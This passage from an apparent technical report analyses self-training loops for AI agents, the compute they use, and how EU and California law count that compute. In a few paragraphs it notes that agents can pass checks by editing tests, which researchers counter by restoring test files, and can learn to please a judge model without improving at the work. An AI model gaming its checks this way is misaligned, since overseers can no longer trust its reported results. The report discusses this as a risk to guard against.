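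*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025) trains a model with 32 billion weights in two roles. In the first, the model explores a real software project, works out how to run the tests, inserts a bug and weakens the tests so that they no longer catch it. Automatic checks confirm that the bug makes some previously passing tests fail and that every changed file contributes to it. In the second, the model has to repair the project, and its only instruction is to satisfy the tests removed in the first role.

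Let *s* be the share of repair attempts that succeed. For a valid bug, the reward for the model that inserted it is

*r* = 1 − 1.8*s* if 0 < *s* < 1, and *r* = −0.8 if *s* is 0 or 1.

An invalid bug gets a reward of −1. A bug that the model repairs in one attempt out of ten gets 0.82, and one it repairs in nine out of ten gets −0.62. The reward therefore favours bugs that the model can repair, but only occasionally.

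During training, the score rose by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and by 7.8 points on the harder SWE-bench Pro. A comparison model did worse throughout. It was trained with the same RL settings and projects, but with bug reports and tests that people had written or selected. Wei and colleagues also trained a model only to repair bugs collected from earlier self-play. It did worse than the model that kept making new bugs, so a supply of fresh tasks seems to matter.

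The instructions for making bugs mattered more than the reward formula. Rewarding every valid bug equally worked almost as well as basing the reward on difficulty. But when the researchers simply asked for a bug, the model tended to change a single line, such as replacing a 0 with a 1, and it learned little from repairing these bugs. Telling it to delete large pieces of code or undo past changes to the project worked better.

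Self-play therefore reduces the shortage of tasks but does not eliminate it. The model can turn its own failed repairs into new bugs, but the researchers stopped after one such step because further steps were likely to produce bugs that overlapped with existing ones. The starting model also had not been through RL, and improvement is probably easiest at that stage. The experiment does not show how long self-play would keep helping a model already heavily trained with it.

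### Other reasons for a plateau

New tasks don't help if the model never solves them. He, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this with Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems in *Beyond Correctness*. They sorted the problems into those the model solved on the first attempt, those it failed at first but solved within four more attempts, and those it failed every time. They then trained the model on 616 of its own solutions to problems from the second group.

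On new problems, the trained model solved 47.2 percent of those in the middle group but only 3.9 percent of those that the original model had never solved. Of 735 test problems, it solved about 60 that the original model had failed and failed about 51 that the original had solved, so the total score rose only from 50.6 to 51.8 percent. Some of the change in both directions is luck, since the groups depend on a handful of attempts by the original model. But training on problems at the edge of the model's ability did little for harder ones, at least in a single round. In STaR's addition task, by contrast, training on short sums soon helped the model solve longer ones.

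Another cause is the loss of variety that Kruszewski and colleagues found in formal proofs, which leaves fewer new successes to train on in the next round. The one-line bugs in self-play are a similar problem in task generation.

Repeated training also relies more heavily on the verifier. In *WHALE*, a long search for a mathematics scaffold kept raising the score on the 256 problems it used, but added only 0.2 points on the test. In another run, each search was too short to tell good scaffolds from ones that scored well by chance. One search chose a lucky scaffold, the model adapted to it, and the run became so unstable that the researchers stopped it.

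In these mild cases, the system fitted itself to chance features of the score. An agent can also learn to pass the check without solving the task. Wei and colleagues restore the original test files before judging a repair, because an agent could otherwise pass by editing the tests. Runs that pass this way make up a larger share of the training data as the loop moves on to harder tasks. Hebbar and colleagues warn that changing the scaffold and the weights together makes this problem worse, because both adapt to the same fixed verifier. The resulting system can score well on that verifier and fail when anything around it changes.

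### New abilities or better odds?

Whether the loop can keep producing gains for long depends partly on what RL does to a language model, which is the subject of an older dispute. RL may teach the model to solve problems it could not solve before, or it may only make it choose more reliably among solutions it could already produce.

Researchers try to settle this by comparing pass@*k* before and after training, for values of *k* from one to several hundred or more. They sample *n* attempts at each problem, count the number *c* that are correct, and estimate

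pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts from *n*. The fraction is the chance that *k* attempts drawn from the sample are all wrong. Averaging over problems gives one curve for the original model and one for the trained model.

Suppose the original model solves 60 of 100 problems with probability 0.05 per attempt and has no chance on the rest, while the trained model solves 50 of them with probability 0.8 and has no chance on the others. With one attempt per problem, the trained model solves 40 percent on average and the original model solves 3 percent. With eight attempts, the trained model still leads by 50 percent to 20. The original model catches up at about 35 attempts, and with 128 it solves 60 percent. In this example, training made the model much more useful but reduced the number of problems it could ever solve.

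Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, found crossings like this in mathematics, code and visual reasoning. The models trained with RL did better on a single attempt, but the original models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. They concluded that RL, as then practised, mostly raised the probability of solutions the original models could already produce. Distillation from a stronger model did extend the range of problems a model could solve.

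Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) argued in *ProRL* that such experiments had stopped too early and covered too few kinds of task. They trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. The trained model beat the original across a wide range of *k*, including on some tasks where the original failed no matter how many attempts it had. The gains were largest on tasks where the original model was weakest. On mathematics, where it already did fairly well, the gains at high *k* were sometimes small or absent.

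These findings are compatible, because training on familiar problems can narrow the range of problems a model can solve, and longer training on unfamiliar ones can extend it. The test can also understate or overstate a model's ability. A model with a 0.1 percent chance of solving a problem on each attempt will fail all 256 attempts 77 percent of the time, so a score of zero doesn't prove that it had no chance. A model that makes hundreds of attempts at a problem with a short numerical answer may also guess correctly.

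Evidence from 2026 has not settled the question for agents. *Beyond Correctness* supports the sceptics, though it used fine-tuning and one small on-policy experiment instead of prolonged RL. *SIA* supports the opposite view. After training, gpt-oss-120b wrote a program for a graphics chip that ran in 1,017 microseconds, while the best one from scaffold changes alone took 12,483. Hebbar and colleagues report that the trained model used techniques the original never produced in any scaffold, but they did not measure how often the original would have found them in thousands of attempts. The multi-round experiments described above mainly report average success on single attempts, which can't show whether a model gained new abilities or became more reliable at using those it already had.

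The distinction may matter less in practice for long tasks. Suppose a job has 20 steps and the model gets each one right half the time. It will complete the whole job about once in a million attempts. If training raises the success rate of each step to 95 percent, the model will complete the job about 36 percent of the time. Training has only made it more reliable at steps it could already do, but a developer would probably never have seen it complete the whole job before training.

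The dispute is mostly about models that learn from their own unaided attempts, while the loop in this report can also use better tools, advice or a stronger reviewer. In *FailForge*, for example, general advice helped the teacher more than extra attempts did. If each round brings a better scaffold, what the bare model could do at the start does not set a fixed limit on later rounds.

### Ord's argument that RL scales poorly

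Even if RL does add abilities, continuing it may eventually require too much computation. In October 2025, Ord used charts that OpenAI had published for its reasoning models o1 and o3 to argue that RL needs far more additional computation than other methods for the same improvement.

On the mathematics test in those charts, letting o1 reason with 100 times as much computation raised its score from about 20 to 80 percent. Using 100 times as much computation for RL raised it only from about 33 to 66 percent. At that rate, going from 20 to 80 percent would take 10,000 times as much RL computation. In a later chart that included o3, the score rose at a similar rate, from about 26 to 88 percent over a 10,000-fold increase in RL computation.

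Ord combined this with estimates that increasing pre-training 100-fold helps about as much as increasing computation at the time of use 1,000-fold. RL needs twice as many factors of ten as computation at the time of use for the same gain, so matching that increase in pre-training would take a millionfold increase in RL. RL is inefficient partly because a long attempt yields only a single score, whereas pre-training gives the model something to learn from at every token.

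Scaling up RL was nonetheless inexpensive at first, because it started as a small share of the training cost. If RL adds 1 percent to the cost of training a model, using ten times as much raises that to 10 percent. Once RL costs as much as pre-training, using ten times as much multiplies the total cost by 5.5. Ord thought that the leading developers were close to this point and that one more tenfold increase would end inexpensive progress from RL. He also attributed most of the early improvement to longer reasoning, which users pay for each time they use the model, and a smaller part to better answers of the same length.

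The argument is a good reason to doubt that repeating the same RL indefinitely will keep producing similar gains. The exact figures are less certain, because they come mostly from one kind of mathematics test and from charts on which OpenAI had removed the numbers from the computation axis. They also describe particular training methods, and a better method can get more from the same computation. In *WHALE*, the best schedule on search questions scored 14.5 points higher than training alone with 44 percent fewer attempts, though with a very small model. On-policy distillation also avoids relying on a single score per attempt, at least when a suitable teacher exists.

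Progress has continued since Ord wrote, but outsiders can't use the strongest closed models to test Ord's estimate directly because their developers disclose too little about training.

### Work that is harder to check

Most of this evidence comes from mathematics, code and simulated environments, where a computer can check thousands of attempts quickly and cheaply. Software is especially convenient for self-play, because a model can break a working program and compare any repair with the original. But if one removed a clause from a good contract and asked a model to repair it, a lawyer would have to judge the result, because a different clause might be just as good as the original.

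Checking answers can be complicated even for simple questions. In *WHALE*, another language model judged the answers to the search questions by comparing them with known correct ones. Its instructions tell it to reject answers that list several candidates or copy out a whole passage containing the right name. For a business strategy or a medical treatment plan, there is no single correct answer to compare with, and results may take months or years to appear. An agent that learned from a judge's opinion over many rounds could get better at getting the judge's approval without improving at the work.

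The loop can still work with an imperfect judge. When He, Zhang and colleagues used a model's judgement instead of WebArena's exact checks to choose training runs, the final score fell only from 42.7 to 40.2 percent. But it is fairly easy to judge whether an agent has bought the right item or changed the right setting, and they expect success to be much less clear-cut outside such tests.

Some of what a model learns from checkable work may carry over to other work. The company model that practised mostly on renaming tasks also became better at fixing bugs, though both are programming tasks. Even if progress were confined to mathematics and code, it could matter a great deal, since much of AI research consists of writing programs and running experiments with measurable results.

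## How much computation does the loop use?

Fine-tuning a small model on a thousand runs takes a few hours on one chip. In a large project on hard tasks, generating the attempts usually takes more computation than training on them, and several rounds together can use a substantial fraction of the computation used to train the original model.

### Six operations to train, two to generate

When a model processes a token, each weight takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, so generating text takes about 2 operations per weight per token. Training starts with the same calculation and then works backwards through the layers to find out how each weight should change. This backward pass takes about 4 more operations per weight, 2 to carry the error back to the previous layer and 2 to calculate the change to the weights. For a model with *N* weights and a text of *T* tokens, therefore,

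training ≈ 6*NT* and generation ≈ 2*NT*.

*Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) and *Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone* (2026) both use these estimates. Many large models use only some of their weights for each token, and for those models *N* counts only the active weights.

Suppose a developer generates *k* attempts for every run it keeps, all of the same length, with a teacher the same size as the student, and trains on each kept run once. Generation then takes 2*kNT* per kept run and training takes 6*NT*, so the ratio of generation to training is *k*/3. If one attempt in three is good enough to keep, the two cost the same. With a teacher of a different size and *E* passes over the data, the ratio becomes

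*k* · *N*(teacher) / (3 · *E* · *N*(student)).

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) gives a realistic value for *k*. Its teacher, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, attempted 5,000 travel-planning tasks, and the researchers kept 1,198 runs, or about one in four. They trained a 7-billion-weight student on those runs for four passes. If the teacher and student had been the same size, generating all the attempts would have taken about a third as much computation as training. But the teacher has about 37 billion active weights, so generation took nearly twice as much computation as training.

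RL trains on failed attempts too, so the success rate doesn't affect the ratio of training compute to generation compute. Generating a token takes 2*N* FLOPs and training on it takes 6*N*, for a total of 8*N*. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) uses a multiplier of either 8 or 10, depending on the setup. If one attempt in ten succeeds, rejection sampling takes 26*NT* per success (20 for generation and 6 for training), while RL on all ten attempts takes 80*NT*.

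Some methods devote an even larger share of their computation to generation. *Agentic ESOpt* (2026) tries small random changes to the weights and moves towards the ones that score well, which requires no backward pass. On two mathematics tasks it sampled twice as many attempts as ordinary RL but used about half the operations.

### A small case

In *Harness-Zero*, Ye and colleagues trained a model with 9 billion weights on 1,269 runs, with two passes over the data. If each run is 50,000 tokens long, training took

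6 × (9 × 10⁹) × (1,269 × 50,000 × 2) ≈ 7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP,

or about six hours on one A100 at full speed. The assumed length is probably too high. The researchers dropped any run longer than 65,536 tokens, so the total can't exceed 9 × 10¹⁸. In chemistry, which supplied 500 of the runs, the trained student read and wrote only about 18,000 tokens per task.

Ye and colleagues collected 1,641 runs to get these 1,269, so *k* was only 1.3. At the same assumed length, the student's share of the generation took 1.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. GPT-5.6 Sol also reviewed every step, and OpenAI doesn't publish its size. If it has 100 billion active weights, reading each run once would take 1.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, more than twice as much as the training. The true figure should be higher, because the reviewer also read guidance files and wrote many of the steps. Kimi K3's work on the specialised scaffolds adds further computation.

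*Marathoner* trained a student of the same size on far more data, making five passes over 40,820 runs with a limit of 256,000 tokens per run. If every run had reached that limit, the fine-tuning would have taken 2.8 × 10²¹ FLOP, about 400 times as much as in *Harness-Zero*.

### A large case

For a project at a large company, assume that

- the student and the teacher each have 50 billion active weights;
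- the developer keeps one million runs per round, each 50,000 tokens long;
- each kept run takes ten attempts, and failed attempts are as long as successful ones;
- the developer trains on each kept run once, and generates new runs for every round.

The kept runs contain 5 × 10¹⁰ tokens, so training takes 6 × (5 × 10¹⁰) × (5 × 10¹⁰) = 1.5 × 10²² FLOP. The attempts contain ten times as many tokens, so generation takes 2 × (5 × 10¹⁰) × (5 × 10¹¹) = 5 × 10²² FLOP. Ten rounds take 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP for training and 5 × 10²³ for generation.

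None of these inputs is a company's actual figure, and some could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. Each row below changes only what it names:

| Assumption | Training, one round | Generation, one round | Both, ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 1.5 × 10²² | 5 × 10²² | 6.5 × 10²³ |
| Half of attempts succeed | 1.5 × 10²² | 1 × 10²² | 2.5 × 10²³ |
| One attempt in 100 succeeds | 1.5 × 10²² | 5 × 10²³ | 5.2 × 10²⁴ |
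| Teacher has 500 billion active weights | 1.5 × 10²² | 5 × 10²³ | 5.2 × 10²⁴ |
| Runs are 200,000 tokens long | 6 × 10²² | 2 × 10²³ | 2.6 × 10²⁴ |
| Five passes over the data | 7.5 × 10²² | 5 × 10²² | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 200,000 tokens, one in 100 succeeds | 6 × 10²² | 2 × 10²⁴ | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |

Training compute varies by a factor of five across these rows, and generation compute varies by a factor of 200. The success rate matters most because it can fall very low, especially on the hard tasks that later rounds depend on. In the last row, generation accounts for 97 percent of the total, so a rule that counted only the weight updates would miss nearly all of the computation.

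For comparison, pre-training a model with 50 billion active weights on 15 trillion tokens, about as many as DeepSeek-V3 used, takes 4.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Under the original assumptions, ten rounds of the loop add 14 percent to that, including 3 percent for training and the rest for generation.

### What the simple formula leaves out

The estimates count only operations that involve the weights. They leave out attention, the step in which a model compares each token with the tokens before it, which takes more computation as the text gets longer. In a standard design, attention increases the total by a fraction of roughly *n*/(12*d*), where *n* is the length of the run in tokens and *d* is the number of values representing each token. A standard model with 50 billion weights might have a *d* of about 8,000. Attention would then increase the total by about half at 50,000 tokens and triple it at 200,000.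 Many recent models use forms of attention that need less computation, so these figures are closer to an upper limit.

An agent also sends its whole history back to the model at every step. Shen and colleagues estimated that a typical coding run of 32,000 tokens involves 35 calls to the model, which together resend 749,000 tokens of earlier text. Servers normally store the intermediate results for text they have already processed, and the formula assumes that they do. Without that storage, the model would process about 24 times as many tokens, and the computation for generation in the large case would rise from 5 × 10²² to about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP per round.

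Other omissions make the formula's estimate too high. *Harness-Zero* used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. Training still carries the error back through every layer, but it doesn't calculate changes to the frozen weights. This removes about 2 of the 6 operations and lowers the estimate for *Harness-Zero* to about 4.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. LoRA doesn't reduce the computation needed for generation. Most developers leave tool output out of the training target, but this saves almost no computation because the model still has to process that text.

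FLOP counts also understate how long generation takes. A chip can train on thousands of tokens at once, but an agent generates its tokens one after another, and the chip spends much of that time fetching weights from memory. In *SERA*, the teacher, GLM-4.5-Air, has about 12 billion active weights and the student has 32 billion, so generating a run should take an eighth as many operations as training on it once. Each example uses two teacher runs, so generation should take a quarter as many operations as training, but it took 2.3 times as many chip-hours.

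In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, assumes that chips reach 15 to 35 percent of their peak speed in pre-training and fine-tuning, but 5 to 20 percent in RL, which consists largely of generation. At the midpoints of those ranges, ten rounds of the large case would take about 1.3 million hours on H100 chips, the generation after the A100, and nearly 90 percent of those hours would go to generation. At $2 an hour, this would cost $2.6 million, which many companies could afford but a hobbyist or a university group couldn't.

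### Is post-training still small beside pre-training?

According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), post-training, meaning all the fine-tuning and RL after pre-training, took about 5,000 of the model's 2.788 million chip-hours, or less than 0.2 percent. Part of that post-training distilled reasoning from the DeepSeek-R1 models, and the figure excludes the compute used to train them. The large case above would take almost half as many chip-hours as all of DeepSeek-V3's training.

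The clearest recent breakdown comes from *Thomson* (2026), which describes a model for legal and other professional work that its developers built from an open Qwen model. They trained it further on documents and then ran two stages of RL, some of it on long research tasks with tools. Their figures for the larger version are:

| Stage | FLOP | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Continued pre-training | 2.5 × 10²³ | 36,300 |
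| Training on preferred answers | 5 × 10²¹ | 1,000 |
| RL, including the models that graded answers | 2.0 × 10²³ | 50,500 |
| Total | 4.6 × 10²³ | 87,800 |

RL took 44 percent of the operations and 57 percent of the chip-hours. The simple formula leaves out the models that graded the answers, which used about an eighth of the RL operations. The FLOP figures may be too high, because they are based on chips running at 85 percent of peak speed in continued pre-training, far above Epoch AI's range. If the chips ran at 30 percent of peak throughout, the total would be less than half as large, and RL's share of the operations would rise to 57 percent.

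These shares leave out the pre-training of the Qwen model, which probably took many times more computation than everything in the table. RL is therefore a large part of the computation Thomson's developers used, but a small part of the total behind the finished model. Other companies also build on existing models. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, used the same Kimi K2.5 checkpoint for Composer 2.5 and its predecessor, so the improvement between them came from additional training after Kimi's own.

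Academic projects use much less computation. In *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), one RL run on agentic coding with a 32-billion-weight model took about 16 hours on 256 H100s. At the speeds Epoch AI assumes for RL, that is between 0.7 × 10²¹ and 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports about 61,000 H100-hours for all of its experiments, or between 1 × 10²² and 4 × 10²² FLOP at the same speeds. That is roughly the computation used to train one round in the large case.

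Estimates of how the strongest closed models split computation between pre-training and RL are mostly guesswork. Ord thought the two were nearly equal by late 2025. Epoch AI replied that there is little public data on the returns to RL, and that RL has probably become more efficient since the models Ord examined. Experiments on small models suggest that a large share for RL would be sensible. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, the best RL share of total computation rose from about 20 percent for a model with 50 million weights to 28 percent for one with 680 million. A frontier developer who followed these results would use about 40 percent as much computation for RL as for pre-training. But the trend may not continue in frontier models, because the models tested were tiny and the experiments did not involve agents.

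The total training compute for frontier models is a little better known. Anthropic's chief science officer said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP in training, as reported in Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. If RL made up a quarter of the training compute for a model near that limit, it would take 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 40 times as much as all ten rounds of the large case, which would make the large case a medium-sized project by comparison.

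Pre-training is also becoming more efficient, which makes the loop larger by comparison. The AI company Magic reports in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) that it matched the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro at predicting text with about a fiftieth of the computation. That took roughly 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP, about half as much as pre-training GPT-3. In the large case, ten rounds of weight updates take about the same amount, and generating the trajectories takes three times as much. A developer with such an efficient recipe could therefore easily use more computation on the loop than on pre-training the original model.

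Copying an existing agent's skills into a small model takes little computation, as in *Harness-Zero* and *SERA*. Weight updates can also take little when a developer keeps a modest number of runs. Frontier RL takes a lot. Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, compares the situation to pre-training in early 2023, when the resources needed were starting to put it out of reach of most researchers.

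The final training run is also only part of a developer's spending on computation. Epoch AI estimates that final runs accounted for 9.6 percent of OpenAI's spending on computation for research and development, 12.3 percent of Z.ai's and 22.6 percent of MiniMax's. The rest includes experiments and failed runs. A developer usually has to try several scaffolds, filters and data mixtures before finding a loop that works, and the estimates for the small and large cases exclude those trials.

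Generating a run also takes less hardware than it used to. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the raw computing capacity of its chips grew 2.6-fold, so a given amount of hardware could produce almost twice as many runs as a year earlier. Developers may respond by making more attempts at harder tasks instead of using less computation.

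### Costs that FLOP do not show

FLOP totals leave out the computation used to run the agents' environments, and *Agentic ESOpt* explicitly excludes it from its comparison. In *Marathoner*, each attempt ran in its own sandbox with 4 ordinary processors, 10 gigabytes of memory and 40 gigabytes of disk space. Each RL step used 32 tasks with eight attempts each, so running them all at once would take 1,024 processors. Kimi K3 probably made about 159,000 attempts to collect the fine-tuning data. If each took three hours, the sandboxes used about 1.9 million processor-hours.

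Building tasks takes computation as well as labour. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* used about 3,500 H100-hours and $2,800 in closed-model fees to generate its environments and tasks, which is small next to the 61,000 hours of experiments. The researchers could generate their tasks automatically, which is much less work than restoring old software projects.

People may be the scarcest resource. Shen and colleagues say that RL for coding agents typically needs 64 or more chips and months of engineering to build sandboxes, and that recent papers on it average at least 12 authors. They chose fine-tuning partly because they had three researchers and 32 chips. Much of this work is needed only once, though. A developer who already has the tasks, the sandboxes and a working training program needs little more than computation for another round.

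## What do laws and treaty proposals count as training compute?

The EU counts the computation a developer uses to generate its own training trajectories, including those it discards. California's law doesn't mention this computation, and the draft treaty introduced earlier leaves its status unclear. In the large case from the previous section, ten rounds of the loop stay well below the European and Californian thresholds. They exceed the treaty's limit only if a regulator adds the rounds together.

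In that case, each round takes 1.5 × 10²² FLOP for weight updates and 5 × 10²² FLOP for generation. The comparisons below assume the company starts from a model pre-trained with 4.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

### What counts towards the EU's 10²⁵

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", its term for large-scale risks specific to the most advanced models. The act presumes that a model has systemic risk once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider must then notify the European Commission within two weeks, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. A provider can try to show that its model is not among the most advanced, and the Commission can designate a model that used less compute as having systemic risk.

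The act itself gives only pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as examples of what belongs in the total. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a provider should generally count all the computation that contributed to the model's capabilities. If it trains on synthetic data that are not public, it must count the forward passes (the calculations a model performs to produce text) used to generate those data, including any it discarded. In the Commission's example, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the computation for all 100.

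That is rejection sampling, so the rule closely matches the loop. In the large case, the company would report 4.5 × 10²⁴ for pre-training, 1.5 × 10²³ for ten rounds of updates and 5 × 10²³ for generation, for a total of about 5.2 × 10²⁴, roughly half the threshold.

The rounds add up because the Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after the start of pre-training, whether before or after release, as work on the same model. A provider that starts below the threshold has to keep a running total for as long as the model exists. At 6.5 × 10²² FLOP per round, the company would cross 10²⁵ FLOP in the 85th round, or in the 367th if only weight updates counted.

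With harder tasks, generation can push the total over the threshold in far fewer rounds. If one attempt in 100 succeeds instead of one in ten, the total after ten rounds is 9.7 × 10²⁴, just under the threshold. If the runs are also 200,000 tokens long, the total is 2.5 × 10²⁵, compared with 5.1 × 10²⁴ without generation.

### Some unclear cases

The guidelines accept any method of estimating compute that is accurate to within 30 percent in the provider's best judgement. One method multiplies the number of chips, the time they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. That share is hard to know for generation. Epoch AI gives a range of 5 to 20 percent for RL, so a careless assumption could change the estimate fourfold.

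The total also depends on whether the company's servers store intermediate results. Without that storage, generation in the large case would take about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP per round, and ten rounds would bring the total to about 1.7 × 10²⁵, above the threshold, even though the training data would be the same. A provider might invoke the Commission's exemption for recalculating intermediate results to save memory, but that exemption was probably written for recalculation during training.

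Providers can also leave out the computation used to train auxiliary models, such as a reward model that scores attempts in RL. The exemption doesn't cover running those models, so the computation used to run the graders in *Thomson*, about an eighth of its RL operations, would seem to count under the general rule.

Research that improves a model only through what humans learn from it is also exempt, as are failed experiments in generating data. The first exemption fits a researcher who tries five scaffolds and learns which one works. It fits less well when a model does the learning, as in *Harness-Zero*, where Kimi K3 rewrote the scaffolds after reading the student's failures. K3's computation contributed to the student's training without a human first learning the lessons, so it would appear to count under the general rule. The guidelines don't discuss such a case.

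Public synthetic data are exempt because a developer may be unable to tell them from other text on the internet. A company could exploit this exemption by publishing its runs, which might remove 5 × 10²³ FLOP from the total in the large case. If the company published only the successes, the Commission could argue that the discarded attempts still count. Publishing would also give competitors ten million successful runs, which should discourage most companies.

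### Does the teacher's training count?

Under the guidelines, a provider does not have to count the computation used to train a "parent" model in distillation. A company that repeated *Marathoner*'s method would count the operations Kimi K3 performed to generate the runs, but not the much larger number used to train it.

The annex to the guidelines contradicts a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, which tells companies that distilled models must take into account the FLOP used to create the original model. The firm's description does fit models that reuse existing weights, because a provider that starts from such weights has to include the computation that trained them. One example is a quantised model, which stores each weight with fewer digits.

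Both rules apply to self-distillation. One exempts the teacher's training, but the other counts the computation used to produce the student's starting weights, which are the teacher's own. The sensible reading is that the company counts the original pre-training once, as in the total of 5.2 × 10²⁴ above.

A company that distils its own large model into a small one might face the same duties for both. The European Commission defines a model broadly and lists distillation among the techniques that make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins, so the Commission could treat the small model as a further stage of the large one. That argument is weaker if the small model started from fresh weights, and it would not apply to another company that had only bought access to the large model.

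Even the part of the teacher's work that counts can be hard to estimate when the teacher's size is secret, as with GPT-5.6 Sol in *Harness-Zero*. An outsider's guess could easily be wrong by a factor of three or more, far outside the 30 percent margin. The error makes no difference for a project as small as *Harness-Zero*, but it could matter for a company that bought millions of runs from a closed model.

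### Training someone else's model

Many companies build on a model another company has published. Under the guidelines, such a company becomes the provider of a new model only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough test, the Commission asks whether the modification used more than a third of the compute that trained the original.

For the model in the large case, the one-third threshold is 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Ten rounds of weight updates use a tenth of that, and including generation brings the loop to only 43 percent. A small project such as the one by Ebrahimi and colleagues, at 2.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP or less, is far below the threshold.

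There is also a strong case that generation doesn't count here, because for a model without systemic risk the Commission uses a narrower definition of training compute, which covers only computation that directly contributes to weight updates. Suppose the company runs ten rounds of the most demanding version of the loop, with long runs and one success in 100 attempts. These rounds use 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than four times the original pre-training compute. Only 6 × 10²³ FLOP of this goes into updates, so the company would stay below the one-third threshold while producing a model whose total compute, including generation, is well above 10²⁵ FLOP.

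I doubt that the Commission intended this result. The compute test is only an indication, so the Commission could fall back on the basic question of whether the modification significantly changed the model's capabilities. DLA Piper expects the two tests to give different results in practice. Its lawyers have seen institutions quickly change what open models can do by fine-tuning them with modest amounts of data and far less than one-third of the original compute.

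The test can also become stricter if the company can't find out or estimate how much compute trained the original model, because the limit is then a third of a fixed threshold. For a model with systemic risk, that limit is 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. For any other general-purpose model, it is 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, a third of the 10²³ that the Commission uses as a rough sign that a model is general-purpose. In the large case, a company without an estimate would exceed the limit in its third round, counting only weight updates.

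A company that becomes the provider of an ordinary general-purpose model mainly has to document its own changes and the data it used. If the original model had systemic risk, the company takes on all the duties for such models, including notifying the Commission.

### Microsoft's objection

While the guidelines were still in draft, Microsoft asked for the rule on synthetic data to be removed. Its German subsidiary made the request in *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a paper it sent to Germany's economics ministry on 23 June 2025, according to the German parliament's lobbying register (Lobbyregister, *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz*, 2025). Microsoft argued that the computation used to generate synthetic data has no direct connection to what ends up in the final training mixture. It said that a developer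 rarely uses a whole synthetic dataset and cannot feasibly isolate the computation behind the part it does use.

This complaint is reasonable for pre-training, where a developer may mix small parts of many old datasets into trillions of tokens, but it is much less convincing for agent runs. A developer that filters runs with a verifier already records every attempt, and counting discarded attempts removes the need to trace the computation behind each selected one. It is still hard to tell discarded samples, which count, from failed experiments, which don't. A company that generates a million runs, trains on them, dislikes the result and starts again could put those runs in either category.

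Microsoft also wanted the systemic-risk threshold raised to 10²⁶ and an alternative test based on measured capabilities. It pointed out that a compute threshold can miss large improvements made with relatively little compute, which is also the concern here. A draft code of practice let companies avoid repeating some safety work on a modified model if, among other conditions, the model scored no higher than the original on every leading test of general capability. Microsoft proposed a looser condition, under which the model would only have to match or fall below the original in a majority of relevant categories. A model that the loop had made much better at programming, but no better at most other things, could pass that part of the test.

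Another Microsoft request concerned a rule in the draft guidelines that added a modifier's compute to the original model's. Under this rule, a small company could take on the duties of a systemic-risk provider by making a minor change to a model just below 10²⁵ FLOP. Microsoft warned that companies might therefore avoid small safety improvements.

The final guidelines, published less than a month later, kept the rule on synthetic data and the 10²⁵ threshold. Their section on modifiers doesn't include the rule that had worried Microsoft. The Commission can change the threshold without a new act of parliament.

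### The 2026 amendments

The Digital Omnibus on AI amended the AI Act in 2026. The technology lobby group CCIA had complained that the Commission's proposal missed a chance to raise the "outdated" compute threshold (Euronews, 2025). Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* describes the final law, in force since 27 July 2026, as mainly postponing duties for high-risk AI systems, banning some further practices and simplifying other rules. A higher compute threshold is not among those main changes, so the 10²⁵ threshold appears to remain in place.

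The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* describe how the Commission intends to apply the AI Act. According to the guidelines, the Commission has been able to enforce providers' duties with fines since 2 August 2026. The guidelines don't bind the courts, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the ambiguities for good.

### California

California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's figure. According to the full text in AGORA's online collection of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), this total includes compute from the original training run and any later fine-tuning, RL or other material modification. Compute from each round of the loop therefore counts toward the model's total. A separate teacher's training doesn't count, because the student is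 not a modified version of the teacher.

The law does not mention data generation. For RL this may not matter, because generating attempts is part of the method, and "computing for" RL would naturally include it. Rejection sampling is less clear, because the developer can generate the runs months before fine-tuning starts, perhaps on another company's computers, and a lawyer could plausibly call that data preparation. The runs might still count, because the statute lists what the total "shall include", and that list may not be complete.

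A developer may choose between RL and rejection sampling for technical reasons, but the choice can greatly change how much compute legally counts. If the company in the large case used RL on all ten million attempts, each round would take 2 × 10²³ FLOP, all of which would probably count. With rejection sampling on the same attempts, the countable amount could be as little as 1.5 × 10²² FLOP per round, less than a tenth as much.

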